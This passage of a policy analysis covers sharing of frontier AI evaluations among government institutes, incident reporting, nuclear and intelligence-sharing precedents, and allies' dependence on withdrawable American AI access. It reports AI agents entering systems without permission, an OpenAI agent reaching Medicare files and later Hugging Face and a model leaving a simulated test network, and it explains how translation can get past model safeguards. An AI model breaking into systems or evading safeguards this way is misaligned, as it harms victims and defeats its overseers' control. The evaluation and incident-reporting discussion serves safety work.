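The Paris signatories want to use the work of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies. It grew out of the agreement in Seoul, where eleven governments said their new agencies would share information and research on AI systems. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Of these, only Canada and France are also first signatories of the Paris Call, although Finland and the Netherlands have an indirect link to the network through the Commission's AI Office.

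The members are very unequal. AISI has its own laboratory and agreements with the main American developers. Finyear's *IA : création de l'INESIA* explains that France's institute, INESIA, coordinates four existing bodies without creating a new legal entity: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. The prime minister's national security secretariat and a department of the economy ministry steer the work. ANSSI therefore already has a route into joint testing, even though it is not publicly known to have a restricted model.

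Some members also work in pairs. In 2024 Canada and Britain agreed that their institutes would exchange staff and that Canada's institute could use British computing power. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) records that they renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026. Canada may see more of what AISI learns than a country that relies on the public repository, though neither government has said so.

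### What a joint exercise looks like

In a joint exercise, several institutes run the same kind of test and compare their methods. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first one in late 2024, using Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. They found that seemingly minor differences in method could change the result. An institute that lets a model think for longer, or words a question more clearly, may get a higher score from the same model.

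The February 2025 exercise tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Singapore's institute led it, and Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea took part. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, from English, French and Mandarin to less widely supported ones such as Kiswahili and Telugu. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. An AI model and people who knew the language both judged whether the models' answers were safe.

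The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI judge also agreed with the human reviewers less reliably in some cases than in others. An institute that reuses a foreign test and relies on an AI judge may therefore report a difference between two languages that comes partly from the judge. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, more rigorous testing of the instructions given to AI judges, and clearer guidelines for human reviewers.

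If a model's safeguards are weak in one language, attackers anywhere can exploit the gap. An attacker in Moscow can translate a forbidden request into Telugu and translate the answer back. A developer that tests mainly in English could miss this, so institutes with speakers of many languages can offer an American company testing in those languages in return for access.

A third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the part on cybersecurity. The participants used public sets of tasks and both open and closed models. They focused on how to run such tests rather than on which model did best.

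These exercises show that ten institutes can agree on a method. They are much weaker evidence that an American developer would let the institutes test an unreleased model together, because the first two exercises used open-weight models, which anyone can test without permission.

### When can one government rely on another's test?

If AISI tested a new model before release and sent its full results to ANSSI, France could skip the most expensive part of the work, which is designing a simulated network, setting up its defences, and finding flaws in the test itself. Each run on the network is cheap. ANSSI would also not need its own access to the model with the safeguards off, which would help the supplier because thieves would have fewer accounts to steal. If ten governments accepted one tester's findings, one organisation would have this access instead of ten.

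Institutes can also combine their results. A model that fails to take over a network in ten attempts may still be fairly dangerous, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time would fail ten times in a row in about one such test out of 20. If five institutes make ten attempts each, a model that succeeds about 6% of the time would have the same chance of failing all 50. The institutes can add up their attempts only if they test the same version of the model with the same tools and limits, which a common framework would help them do.

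ANSSI would still have to check several things itself. The version on sale in France may be newer than the one AISI tested, or have different safeguards. French hospitals use particular software configured in their own way, and ANSSI may not want to give a foreign institute a faithful copy of their networks. It would also want to test requests in French. ANSSI could rerun a small random sample of AISI's attempts instead of repeating the whole evaluation, and spend the rest of its time on questions specific to France.

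However, a second government would need to see both the score and the records of individual runs. Without the records, it has to trust the tester's competence as well as its honesty. AISI's July evaluation, in which agents attacked real targets, looked quite different once investigators had read the records. The success rate alone would not have shown a partner that the instructions were unclear or that the model had left the simulated network.

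Shared testing can give governments a common view of how dangerous a model is, which removes one possible source of disagreement. In June, for example, Anthropic and the Commerce Department judged the same jailbreak very differently. But a supplier considering access for a foreign bank also needs to know whether the bank can protect its account, which testing the model does not show. Shared testing might even make access harder to get, because if AISI and ANSSI agreed that a model could break into well-defended networks, the United States would have a stronger reason to restrict it.

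### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

On 18 June 2026, the day after the leaders' lunch in Evian, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August. The Australian government did not find out until 10 September, 84 days after the event.

OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to notice the intrusion, depending on when in August it did so, and the Australian government found out 10 to 40 days later. A duty to warn within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened only the second delay, by 9 to 39 days. Shortening the first would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents better or Australia to detect the intrusion itself.

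Even the shorter delay matters to a victim. Once the Australian government knows, it can close the route the agent used, find out which files the agent opened, and check whether anyone else got in the same way. It can also save its computers' activity logs, but many organisations delete these after a few weeks or months, so the best evidence may be gone before the warning comes.

Other countries could also use the warning. An agent that gets into one government's files may try similar systems elsewhere, and the same model may be running for thousands of customers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about three weeks after the Medicare incident. The two cases may have had different causes, but if OpenAI had noticed the Medicare incident immediately, it would have had reason to look more closely at its agents' activity.

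Incident reports also improve the tests. AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra, for example, grew out of its July incident. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, argues in its *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) that monitoring incidents provides the evidence needed to identify, refine and enforce "red lines", the limits on what AI may be used for or allowed to do.

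### Whom should a developer warn?

In the Medicare case, the developer was American and the victim was the Australian government. Existing rules mostly require reports to a particular regulator rather than to whoever was harmed. The European Union's code of practice gives a developer five days to tell the AI Office after it learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. If the code applied to an incident like the Australian one, the AI Office would receive the report and then have to decide whether it could tell the Australian government.

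OpenAI has signed the Paris Call, but Australia has not. The published accounts of the Call do not make clear whether a company must warn only the governments that signed or any government its model has harmed. Warning every harmed government makes far more sense. An agent can break into systems in countries that have not signed, and a government that learns of a break-in from the newspapers will be less willing to approve the company's next product. The company should warn the victim first, then agencies in countries with similar systems. As in coordinated disclosure, a public account can wait until the victim has closed the route the agent used.

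A warning channel would need a shared definition of a serious incident. Agencies would soon stop reading the reports if developers had to file one every time an agent opened the wrong web page. But if developers had to report only proven damage, OpenAI might have had nothing to send Australia until it had finished investigating. A sensible rule would require a short first message as soon as a developer has good reason to think its model entered someone else's system, with details to follow. The participants in Paris made common standards for assessing and reporting serious incidents one of their priorities.

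The Call's promise to clarify who pays for large-scale damage could discourage companies from reporting incidents, because an early report may give a company's opponents evidence for a lawsuit. Lawyers would then advise the company to say as little as possible. Governments could limit this problem by barring the use of a prompt first report in court, while leaving the victim free to prove its case by other means. Confidential channels for whistleblowers would also help, because employees could report an incident that their company had decided to keep quiet.

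Agencies can be slow too. According to OpenAI, AISI's alarms went off in July, but AISI took six days to tell the company that one of its models was involved. That is longer than the 24 hours some governments want to give private companies, though it is not long for a complicated investigation.

France is among those governments, though it has not yet passed the necessary law. Under the Résilience bill, about 15,000 organisations in 18 sectors would have to report cyber incidents within 24 hours, and ANSSI would supervise them. The bill would bring into French law an EU directive that was due by October 2024. The National Assembly took the bill off the agenda again the day before a debate planned for 7 October 2026, according to Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*. A few nights later, hackers heated the refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets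 up to 50°C, using flaws that had been public since August.

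## How have allies shared other dangerous technology?

The United States was deciding how much dangerous technology to share with its allies long before frontier AI models existed. It shared atomic secrets with Britain during the Second World War, stopped in 1946 and began again in 1958. The two countries have also exchanged intercepted communications since the 1940s, and since 2024 American companies have been able to send many military goods to Australia and Britain without an export licence. Macron implied that cooperation on security leads to sharing. If so, better security should have come before wider access in these cases and should help to explain it.

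### The atomic promise and the ban of 1946

President Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. The agreement let American and British scientists working on the same part of the atomic bomb share information freely, but a joint committee had to approve exchanges about building and running large plants. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat unless both decided to end it. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum from the 1950s, explains how the arrangement then broke down.

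In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain soon announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. American negotiators doubted whether they should help build such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. President Harry Truman told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he had understood the memorandum's phrase to cover basic science, not plant designs. Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated on uranium supplies, which benefited them, but much less on matters that would benefit Britain.

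Congress settled the dispute with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The law barred exchanges with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that enforceable international safeguards existed. It also created a category of "restricted data", covering the manufacture of atomic weapons and production of their fuel. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The law made no exception for Britain, and most members of Congress knew nothing of the Quebec Agreement.

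Fear of spies contributed to the ban. While Congress was considering the bill, the public learned that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the wartime project in Canada, had passed secrets to the Soviet Union. But the ban applied to every country regardless of its security, so better vetting of its scientists would not have exempted Britain.

Britain regained some access to American nuclear information because it had uranium. Under a temporary deal from July 1946, Britain and the United States split new ore equally. Britain accumulated far more than it needed while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 they agreed that the United States would get most of the ore and that the two sides would exchange information in nine areas. Arneson's list of American aims in these talks is almost entirely about uranium and does not mention British security.

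### The Fuchs case

Truman's administration made plans to share weapon secrets with Britain and Canada but did not carry them out. In February 1950, while the plans were pending, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had gone to the Los Alamos bomb laboratory with the British team and had given details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Some members of Congress said the case would stir up new opposition to sharing, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive.

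American officials had largely relied on Britain to check its own scientists. The 1946 law required the Federal Bureau of Investigation to investigate the Atomic Energy Commission's employees. But according to an FBI file on Fuchs, nobody could recall the commission asking the bureau to investigate a British or Canadian scientist who would see restricted data. The G7 proposal to have national agencies vet companies in their own countries would require similar trust. If ANSSI approved a French company, Anthropic would have to decide whether to repeat the check.

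In May 1951 Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who had worked on the joint atomic committee in Washington, fled to the Soviet Union. Britain's security record could hardly have looked worse, but Congress loosened the ban that October. *Public Law 235* (1951) let the commission share data on refining uranium, developing reactors and producing bomb fuel if several officials agreed:

1. All the commissioners had to judge that the exchange would substantially help American security, and the commission had to find the recipient's security standards adequate.
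2. The National Security Council had to make a written recommendation.
3. The president had to decide in writing, after considering the recipient's safeguards.
4. A committee of Congress had to have 30 days' notice.

This is the kind of published procedure that allies lacked in 2026. It still gave Britain no way to obtain information on weapon design, which it wanted most, because the law excluded that information no matter how secure the recipient was.

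### Britain's bomb, Sputnik and the treaty of 1958

Britain built its own atomic bomb and tested it in October 1952. An agreement in June 1955 let Britain and the United States share some military information. It required "full security protection" and barred either government from lowering its standards below those in force when the agreement began (FCDO, 1955). American law still prohibited sharing important information about the design of a weapon's nuclear parts.

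On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower within a week, and argued in a second letter that "we have to organise the free world as a whole" against communism. On 25 October, after three days of talks in Washington, the two leaders issued the *Declaration of Common Purpose* (1957), in which Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. The New York Times, quoted in Papers Past, wrote that the administration had decided to fight for the change "with the indirect assistance of the Soviet sputnik".

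Congress passed Public Law 85-479 on 2 July 1958. The president could now approve transfers of material for weapons, and of non-nuclear weapon parts, to a nation that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. He also had to find that each transfer would not be an unreasonable risk. The Federation of American Scientists reported that month that supporters in the Senate debate had made clear only Britain would qualify at the time.

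Britain and the United States signed their treaty the next day. Under the *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy*, published by the United Nations in 1959, each government could give the other information to improve its weapon designs, but neither could hand over a complete weapon. Britain could use what it received only for defence plans in both countries' interests and needed American consent to pass it on. Each government could specify which categories of people could see the information it shared. The security clause was almost the same as in the 1955 agreement.

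### Why did the United States start sharing again?

Better security is the weakest explanation for the timing. The United States had accepted nearly the same written security promise three years earlier and still withheld weapon design. Britain's security practices may have improved more than its written promise did, because it began investigating the backgrounds of officials in sensitive posts in the early 1950s. That probably removed an objection that would otherwise have defeated the bill. But if security had been the main obstacle, Congress would have had good reason to allow the sharing of weapon design once it was satisfied with Britain's safeguards, without also requiring progress on a bomb.

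Britain's nuclear capability explains its agreement with the United States better than the Soviet threat does. Sharing a design with a country that already has the bomb does not create another nuclear power, and that country may have useful ideas to give in return. Within a year the United States also made agreements with Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey, but these were more restricted, according to an official history in the archive of the legal advocacy group ICAAD. Those countries were also in NATO and faced the same Soviet threat, so the threat does not explain Britain's better terms.

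Having a bomb was not enough either, since France exploded one in February 1960 and got no comparable treaty. The phrase "substantial progress" may therefore have been partly a respectable way to favour a country Congress already had in mind. Britain's hydrogen bomb cannot explain Eisenhower's promise, because the first fully successful test came two weeks after the promise. The test may, however, have helped him persuade Congress.

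Sputnik best explains why the change came in 1958. When the satellite went up, Britain had already been a nuclear power for five years, and its security arrangements were familiar. The launch made American technical superiority look less certain and the refusal to pool work with an ally harder to defend. Eisenhower needed little persuading. He later told Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, that exchange with the British should be "full and generous" because anything less would alienate true allies, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. He cited Britain's help with intelligence, radar and the start of the bomb project.

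On 24 October 1957, the day before the declaration, even Eisenhower said that about four applications were too secret to pool until the United States was satisfied that the Soviets knew of them, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1957). A leak does little harm once the adversary has the secret. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when it found that a Chinese model could identify the same flaws as Fable 5.

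### The AUKUS licence exemption

AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021, fits Macron's order of events better. The partners wanted to build submarines and other military technology together, but American arms-export rules required a licence for much of the work. In December 2023 Congress ordered the administration to exempt Australia and Britain if each had export controls comparable to American ones and gave American exports a similar exemption.

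To count as "comparable," each country's controls had to cover exported goods, technical information sent electronically, access by people from third countries, arms brokering and military training, with penalties for violations. The test also explicitly required each country to work with American agencies, including intelligence agencies, against attempts by other countries to acquire the technology.

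Australia's Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 created offences for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside Australia without a permit, for passing on certain Australian exports from one foreign country to another, and for providing some military services to foreigners. The first offence resembles the American rule on deemed exports. American and British recipients are largely exempt. A separate law requires some former defence staff to get permission before working for a foreign military.

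The State Department was not ready to certify Australia or the United Kingdom in April 2024, but it certified both in August, and the licence exemption took effect on 1 September. For an American manufacturer to send drawings of a radar part to a firm in Adelaide under the 2024 rule, the manufacturer must be registered with the State Department, and the firm must be on a list of authorised users that both governments have vetted. The drawings must stay within the three countries, and the part must not be on a list of excluded technologies.

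That list includes many missile technologies. A separate agreement covers nuclear propulsion for the submarines. The Australian government expected the exemption to cover more than 70% of the American defence exports to Australia that had needed a licence under the arms rules, but the rest would still need one.

Australia therefore tightened its controls before it got access. But the alliance determined which countries could apply, and Washington had chosen its partners before it set the security condition. It did not invite Japan or France to qualify by passing similar laws. The condition affected when Australia got the exemption and which Australian firms could use it. The exemption did not protect Australians from the June directive, which came under different export rules.

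### Intelligence sharing under UKUSA

The United States and Britain began sharing intelligence from intercepted communications before they had common rules for protecting it. American codebreakers visited Bletchley Park in Britain early in 1941, before the United States had entered the war, and brought a machine for reading Japanese diplomatic messages. The two countries wrote a fuller agreement in 1943. In March 1946 they signed a peacetime agreement, later called UKUSA, which required both to handle the material under identical security rules and to jointly keep those rules under review. Canada, Australia and New Zealand later joined, forming the Five Eyes.

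Five months after the United States and Britain signed their agreement to share intercepts, the Atomic Energy Act cut off nuclear exchange between them. The United States treated the two cases differently because of what it stood to gain, not because it trusted Britain less with reactors. Both sides gained from pooling intercepts, because Britain had listening stations and experienced codebreakers that the Americans wanted, whereas most of the nuclear information would have gone to Britain.

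An ally could still lose access because of poor security. In 1948 the United States stopped sending classified information to Australia after decoded Soviet messages revealed leaks from the Australian government. Australia founded a domestic security service, ASIO, in 1949, partly to satisfy its allies, and the United States gradually resumed sharing. The reform helped restore access, although Washington also wanted Australia as a Cold War partner. In 1985 the United States stopped sharing much of its intelligence with New Zealand because New Zealand refused to let nuclear-armed ships into its ports, a dispute unrelated to leaks.

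### The precedents compared

| | Wartime atomic work, 1943 | Nuclear treaty, 1958 | UKUSA, 1946 | AUKUS exemption, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the countries shared | Research; some plant information | Weapon information, a submarine reactor and, later, weapon components and materials | Intercepts and codebreaking methods | Many military goods, services and technical data |
| Security condition | Secrecy towards other countries | Standards no lower than at the start; limits on use and onward sharing | Identical handling rules | Comparable export controls; vetted users |
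| Who checked | Mostly each government for its own staff | The president, advised by his agencies; Congress could review the agreement | Intelligence bodies of both countries | The State Department, with the partner governments |
| What else drove the decision | The war and British scientific help | Britain's bomb, Sputnik and Eisenhower's view of allies | The war, then the Soviet threat; useful material from both sides | Competition with China and the submarine project |
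| Could one side withdraw it? | Yes, as Congress did in 1946 | Each transfer was optional, but neither could end the information clause alone before 1968 | Yes, by giving notice | Yes, for future exports |

The security condition mattered in every case, but its role differed. In 2024, Australia met the condition first, which made an exemption possible. Under UKUSA, the condition developed from an exchange that had already begun. In the nuclear case, it was necessary by 1951, but Britain did not get the designs it wanted for another seven years. Security rules also kept changing long after sharing resumed. In 2004, the two governments revised the treaty's security annex to match current practice on personnel and buildings, according to a presidential message published by the Acronym Institute.

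### Where the comparison with AI fails

In 1946 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all bomb fuel in the United States and of the large plants that produced it. The government therefore owned most of what it later chose to share. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, own their models, so a US president's promise to France would not oblige either company to serve a French bank.

The 1958 treaty does resemble the AI case in one part, where the American government agreed to authorise a private seller to supply Britain with a complete submarine reactor, and to authorise sales of replacement fuel for ten years. A similar clause for AI could commit the American government to let a developer serve an ally for a fixed period, while leaving the price and terms to the developer. No ally is publicly known to have such a commitment.

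Sharing nuclear technology also required much more trust in advance, because the United States could not take back what British scientists had learned about its warheads. A developer that hosts Mythos 5 can close an account within minutes, so nuclear-style safeguards would be excessive for ordinary hosted access. The nuclear comparison is much closer when the model weights are on a foreign government's computers.

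AI models also become outdated much faster than warheads did. Britain waited twelve years between the ban and the treaty, and Australia waited more than eight months between the American law and its exemption. In about seven months of 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. An ally that negotiated for Mythos Preview at Australia's pace would have received a model that Anthropic had already replaced three times. The 1958 treaty avoided this problem by covering categories of information, so a new warhead design did not need a new treaty. The AUKUS exemption likewise covers classes of goods. An agreement on AI could similarly cover every model that a developer offers for defensive security work.

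## Can a country rely on access that another government can withdraw?

An agreement covering every new model would still leave France dependent on decisions made in Washington. Even if ANSSI vetted every French user of Mythos 5, shared every warning and kept every password secure, the Commerce Department could still order Anthropic to stop serving France for a reason unrelated to French security. The strongest objection to Macron's order of steps is that cooperation between agencies makes misuse and leaks less likely but doesn't bind the government that controls the supply.

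Suppose, with invented numbers, that French defenders face a 10% chance each year of losing access, half of it from security problems that cooperation could remove and half from politics. The chance of losing access at least once in five years would then be 41%. Cooperation that removed all the security problems would lower it to 23%, which is still too high for an emergency service.

The harm from losing access depends on how a country uses the model. A hospital that searches its software for flaws once a year would have lost little during the 18-day cut-off in June, but one that relies on the model to sort security alarms every night would have been exposed on the first night.

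The risk that another government will cut off access to technology predates frontier AI. In *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, Chavez (2026) recounts that Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, reportedly lost his Microsoft-hosted email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him, but later corrected this testimony after reports that it had warned the court to cut him off or lose the service entirely.

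### Who should hold the switch?

Macron appealed to American self-interest by warning that customers won't buy AI that can be switched off. His prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, gave France a reason to look elsewhere, saying he did not want the country to depend on the goodwill of partners "capable of turning off the access tap", Modern Ghana reports.

Some evidence supports Macron's prediction, though it comes from American customers. AI Central's *Tug-of-War* reports that Chinese models' share of US firms' use on OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models, rose from about 11% before February to over 30%, with a peak of 46%. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek during the June ban. But Chinese models also cost 60 to 90% less than the best American ones, and the comparison starts four months before the ban, so the ban can explain only part of the rise.

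The American argument is that being able to withdraw a model makes it safe to share. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the technical basis for this argument, which is that a developer that publishes a model's weights can never withdraw it. If a supplier could never close an account, it would have to be far surer of each customer before granting access, and many French companies might not get any.

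This argument is convincing for closing a stolen account, but much weaker for cutting off customers in Paris and Tokyo whom nobody had accused of anything. France could accept a developer's power to stop misuse and still ask the US government to limit its own power to cut off customers who have done nothing wrong.

Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the fears are overblown. He calls the June directive a kneejerk response with the only tool available, and says Washington has less self-destructive ways to coerce allies than shutting off the services of its most profitable companies. He may be right about the motive, but a French user loses the model either way. GPPi expects any US administration to use access as "a carrot and stick" while American developers keep their lead.

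According to Axios, the White House now judges allies by how they can help the United States win the AI race, and shared values and security interests are no longer enough. If so, security cooperation between agencies is only one thing an ally can offer, and perhaps not the most valuable. But helping in the AI race did not secure access in 2026 either. Australia, Britain and Japan were among the first to join Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain effort, and the June directive still shut them out.

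### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

In her RUSI commentary, Hurel criticises governments and developers for deciding who gets access on national security grounds without shared, public standards. She expects this to fragment the rules, exclude countries other than the United States, and lead to capture, in which governments shape what developers can offer.

On fragmentation, Hurel asks who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what recourse a rejected applicant has. ENISA's experience supports her concern, since it dealt with each developer separately and got Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1. But she traces selective release to 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages, so national security policy did not create the fragmentation. Separate decisions can also help an applicant. OpenAI offered the EU a cyber model while Anthropic was still withholding its own, and a strict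 common standard might have denied the EU both. Published criteria and a right of appeal would address her complaint without requiring every developer to make the same choice.

Hurel predicts that excluded countries will build their own models or rely more on open-weight ones. In June a British coalition including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The cut-off strengthened a movement that had already begun. The European Commission presented its technology sovereignty package before the directive, and Latin America's Latam-GPT dates from February. The EU also continued to cooperate with Washington, joining Pax Silica on 25 June while Fable 5 was still unavailable.

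The evidence for capture is stronger. Hurel argues that without a common standard, each developer negotiates with the government alone and has little leverage to refuse. Anthropic made its promises to Commerce alone, OpenAI gave officials the names of its first GPT-5.6 customers, and reportedly neither company objected when the White House asked them to withhold models from AISI. Hurel acknowledges that a shared standard would not remove the pressure on developers. It might have helped Anthropic argue in June that Amazon's jailbreak was minor, but Lutnick could still have signed his letter. A developer's promise of continued access therefore gives France little assurance unless the US government makes the same promise.

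### Building a European model

Lecornu announced an extra €655 million for AI on 16 June. Boursorama (2026) reports that the money will support infrastructure, computing capacity, research, companies and industrial sectors, so only part of it could pay for training a frontier model. In August, the Dutch bank Rabobank alone committed up to €2 billion over three years to data, IT and AI, according to *Sovereign AI in Banking*, an article by the consultancy Cognizant. The article also cites former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi's view that European AI laboratories cannot yet compete financially with their global rivals.

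Many government tasks do not need a frontier model. The Mistral-based assistant for a million French civil servants, for example, should cost about €700,000 to install, or 70 cents per person. Finding unknown flaws in well-tested software is much harder, and no European model is publicly known to do it as well as Mythos 5.

A French model would also leave France partly dependent on the United States, because it would probably run on American chips. American companies hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market and European companies 15%, according to Alemanno's *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency*. GPPi explains that Mistral could get an exemption under the American AI Exports Program to be the main model supplier in a package for the French market, with American partners supplying the other layers. That would bring Mistral customers but not end France's reliance on American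 hardware. Still, a hosted model can stop within minutes, whereas chips already installed in France would keep working after an export ban. The ban would make it harder to train the next model.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Europe Doesn't Need to Decouple From US Tech*, an opinion piece from December, asks whether Europe must stop using American technology or simply needs to "know that it can". Ensuring that it can stop is much cheaper than stopping. A ministry could use Mythos 5 while it is available, keep a weaker model installed on its own machines, and practise switching to it once a year. France's €655 million would achieve more if spent on the computers and staff for this than on competing with Anthropic.

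### Falling back on open-weight models

The weaker model could be Chinese instead of French. In July 2026, AISI estimated that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The four-month figure is for GLM-5.2 on short tasks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, but AISI considers this weaker evidence because it is based on fewer networks.

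A newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, narrowed the gap in one respect. In a joint test with AISI, CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But on average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It also failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

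The most recent estimate, from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). GLM-5.3 is the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. The estimate doesn't show that the lag has grown since July, because Epoch and AISI measure it differently.

Some company tests show a smaller gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November test in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in specially built web applications. The best closed model in the test, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 86% per run. The test included no Anthropic model and gave each model a list of leads to check. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that in separate tests by the company Vals,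 DeepSeek completed 73% of network-attack tasks on average and OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model completed 81%.

These averages can hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to the public about two months apart, yet only the newer model could solve AISI's hardened network, as Help Net Security reports. Depending on the task, a six-month lag can therefore mean finding slightly fewer flaws in an ordinary website or being unable to break into a well-defended network.

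A defender that has to wait for an open-weight model mainly loses a head start. Suppose a closed model can find a certain flaw in January and an open-weight model can find it between May and August. A French company that needs three months to install a patch could start using the closed model in January, take one to four months to find the flaw and get a patch made, and still finish installing it before criminals could find the flaw with a downloaded model. If the company has to wait for the open-weight model, it starts searching on the same day as the criminals and stays exposed for at least three months.

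Patches from Project Glasswing's partners give the company some protection in the meantime. The danger is greater for software that only French organisations use, because nobody abroad has much reason to look for vulnerabilities in it.

The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers* argues that a defender with version 4 of a model will lose to an attacker with version 5 if version 5 finds just one more flaw. This is too pessimistic, because the attacker must also reach the flaw, and monitoring or a well-segmented network may stop the attack. Hurel warns that attention to frontier models can distract from basic measures such as secure logins, and thieves needed only advisers' accounts to reach France Travail's records.

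Open-weight models have advantages for defenders too. A ministry can use one without sending its code abroad, and the developer can't withdraw the ministry's copy. They are also cheap. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. A defender could make about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, although repetition won't help if the model lacks the skill for a particular step.

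However, downloaded models will become outdated if Chinese developers stop publishing their newest weights. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, countries with open models may still want assured access to frontier models for a few specialised capabilities. Finding software flaws before anyone else can is an obvious candidate.

### What would make access dependable?

Chavez proposes that the US government limit its own power to cut off allies' access, provided those allies keep reciprocal security commitments. The table lists his main ideas alongside local hosting and mutual dependence.

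| Guarantee | Who would have to agree | Agreed for restricted models by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a cut-off | The US government and the developer | No agreement publicly known |
| Written grounds for suspension | The US government, preferably with Congress | No agreement publicly known; the letter of 30 June has no criteria |
| Continued service for critical defenders | The US government, the developer and the recipient's government | No agreement publicly known |
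| Hosting in the recipient's country | The developer and both governments | No copy on a foreign government's machines publicly known |
| Mutual dependence through chips or markets | Both governments, and the companies that trade | Pax Silica exists but does not guarantee access to models |

Under existing export rules, Commerce can revoke a licence "in whole or in part, without notice". Chavez would normally give a partner notice and a chance to fix the problem, with a faster procedure for narrowly defined emergencies. Notice is hard to justify if the problem is a jailbreak, because attackers could use the model during the notice period. One solution would be to stop the public version immediately but let vetted hospital teams keep theirs for another 30 days. The United States has allowed similar grace periods before, at its own discretion. It let American users of the banned Russian security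 software Kaspersky receive updates for a time, and licensed the Chinese company Huawei to keep existing networks running.

Chavez's acceptable grounds for a cut-off include diversion to banned users, prohibited military use, a serious security breach and the theft of weights. Most of these depend on the recipient's conduct, so France could protect its access by behaving well, and Macron's cooperation between agencies would have a clear reward. But the list ends with "similar damaging actions", which a lawyer could interpret very broadly. The list also fits the June case poorly, since no foreign customer had done anything wrong. For restrictions on a whole model, Chavez would require the government to justify their breadth and choose the narrowest restriction that addresses the concern.

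He also wants AI systems that support essential public services to keep running during a full cut-off. ANSSI would probably have to propose a list of hospitals and electricity companies in advance, and the US government would want to check it. The list would have to be short, because those accounts would stay open while the US government considered the model dangerous.

Local hosting can slow a cut-off. Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it had to stop service, and it has promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations. Chavez points out that a US sanctions order still overrides such contracts. A sealed model on a French ministry's machines could keep running until its licence expired, but it would receive no updates. If open-weight models continue to trail the best closed models by four to seven months,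 one that the ministry could download would match the sealed model in about that time, so the sealed copy would give the ministry roughly half a year to adjust.

The developer also has to commit itself, because it can limit a service without any government order. SpaceX did this when it restricted Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite internet.

The closest existing guarantee covers chips. The Trump administration has promised the United Arab Emirates continued access to American chips as long as it meets agreed security terms, and officials called the promise "ironclad" this spring. This resembles Macron's sequence, in which countries make security commitments in return for supply. But the promise isn't law and doesn't cover AI models.

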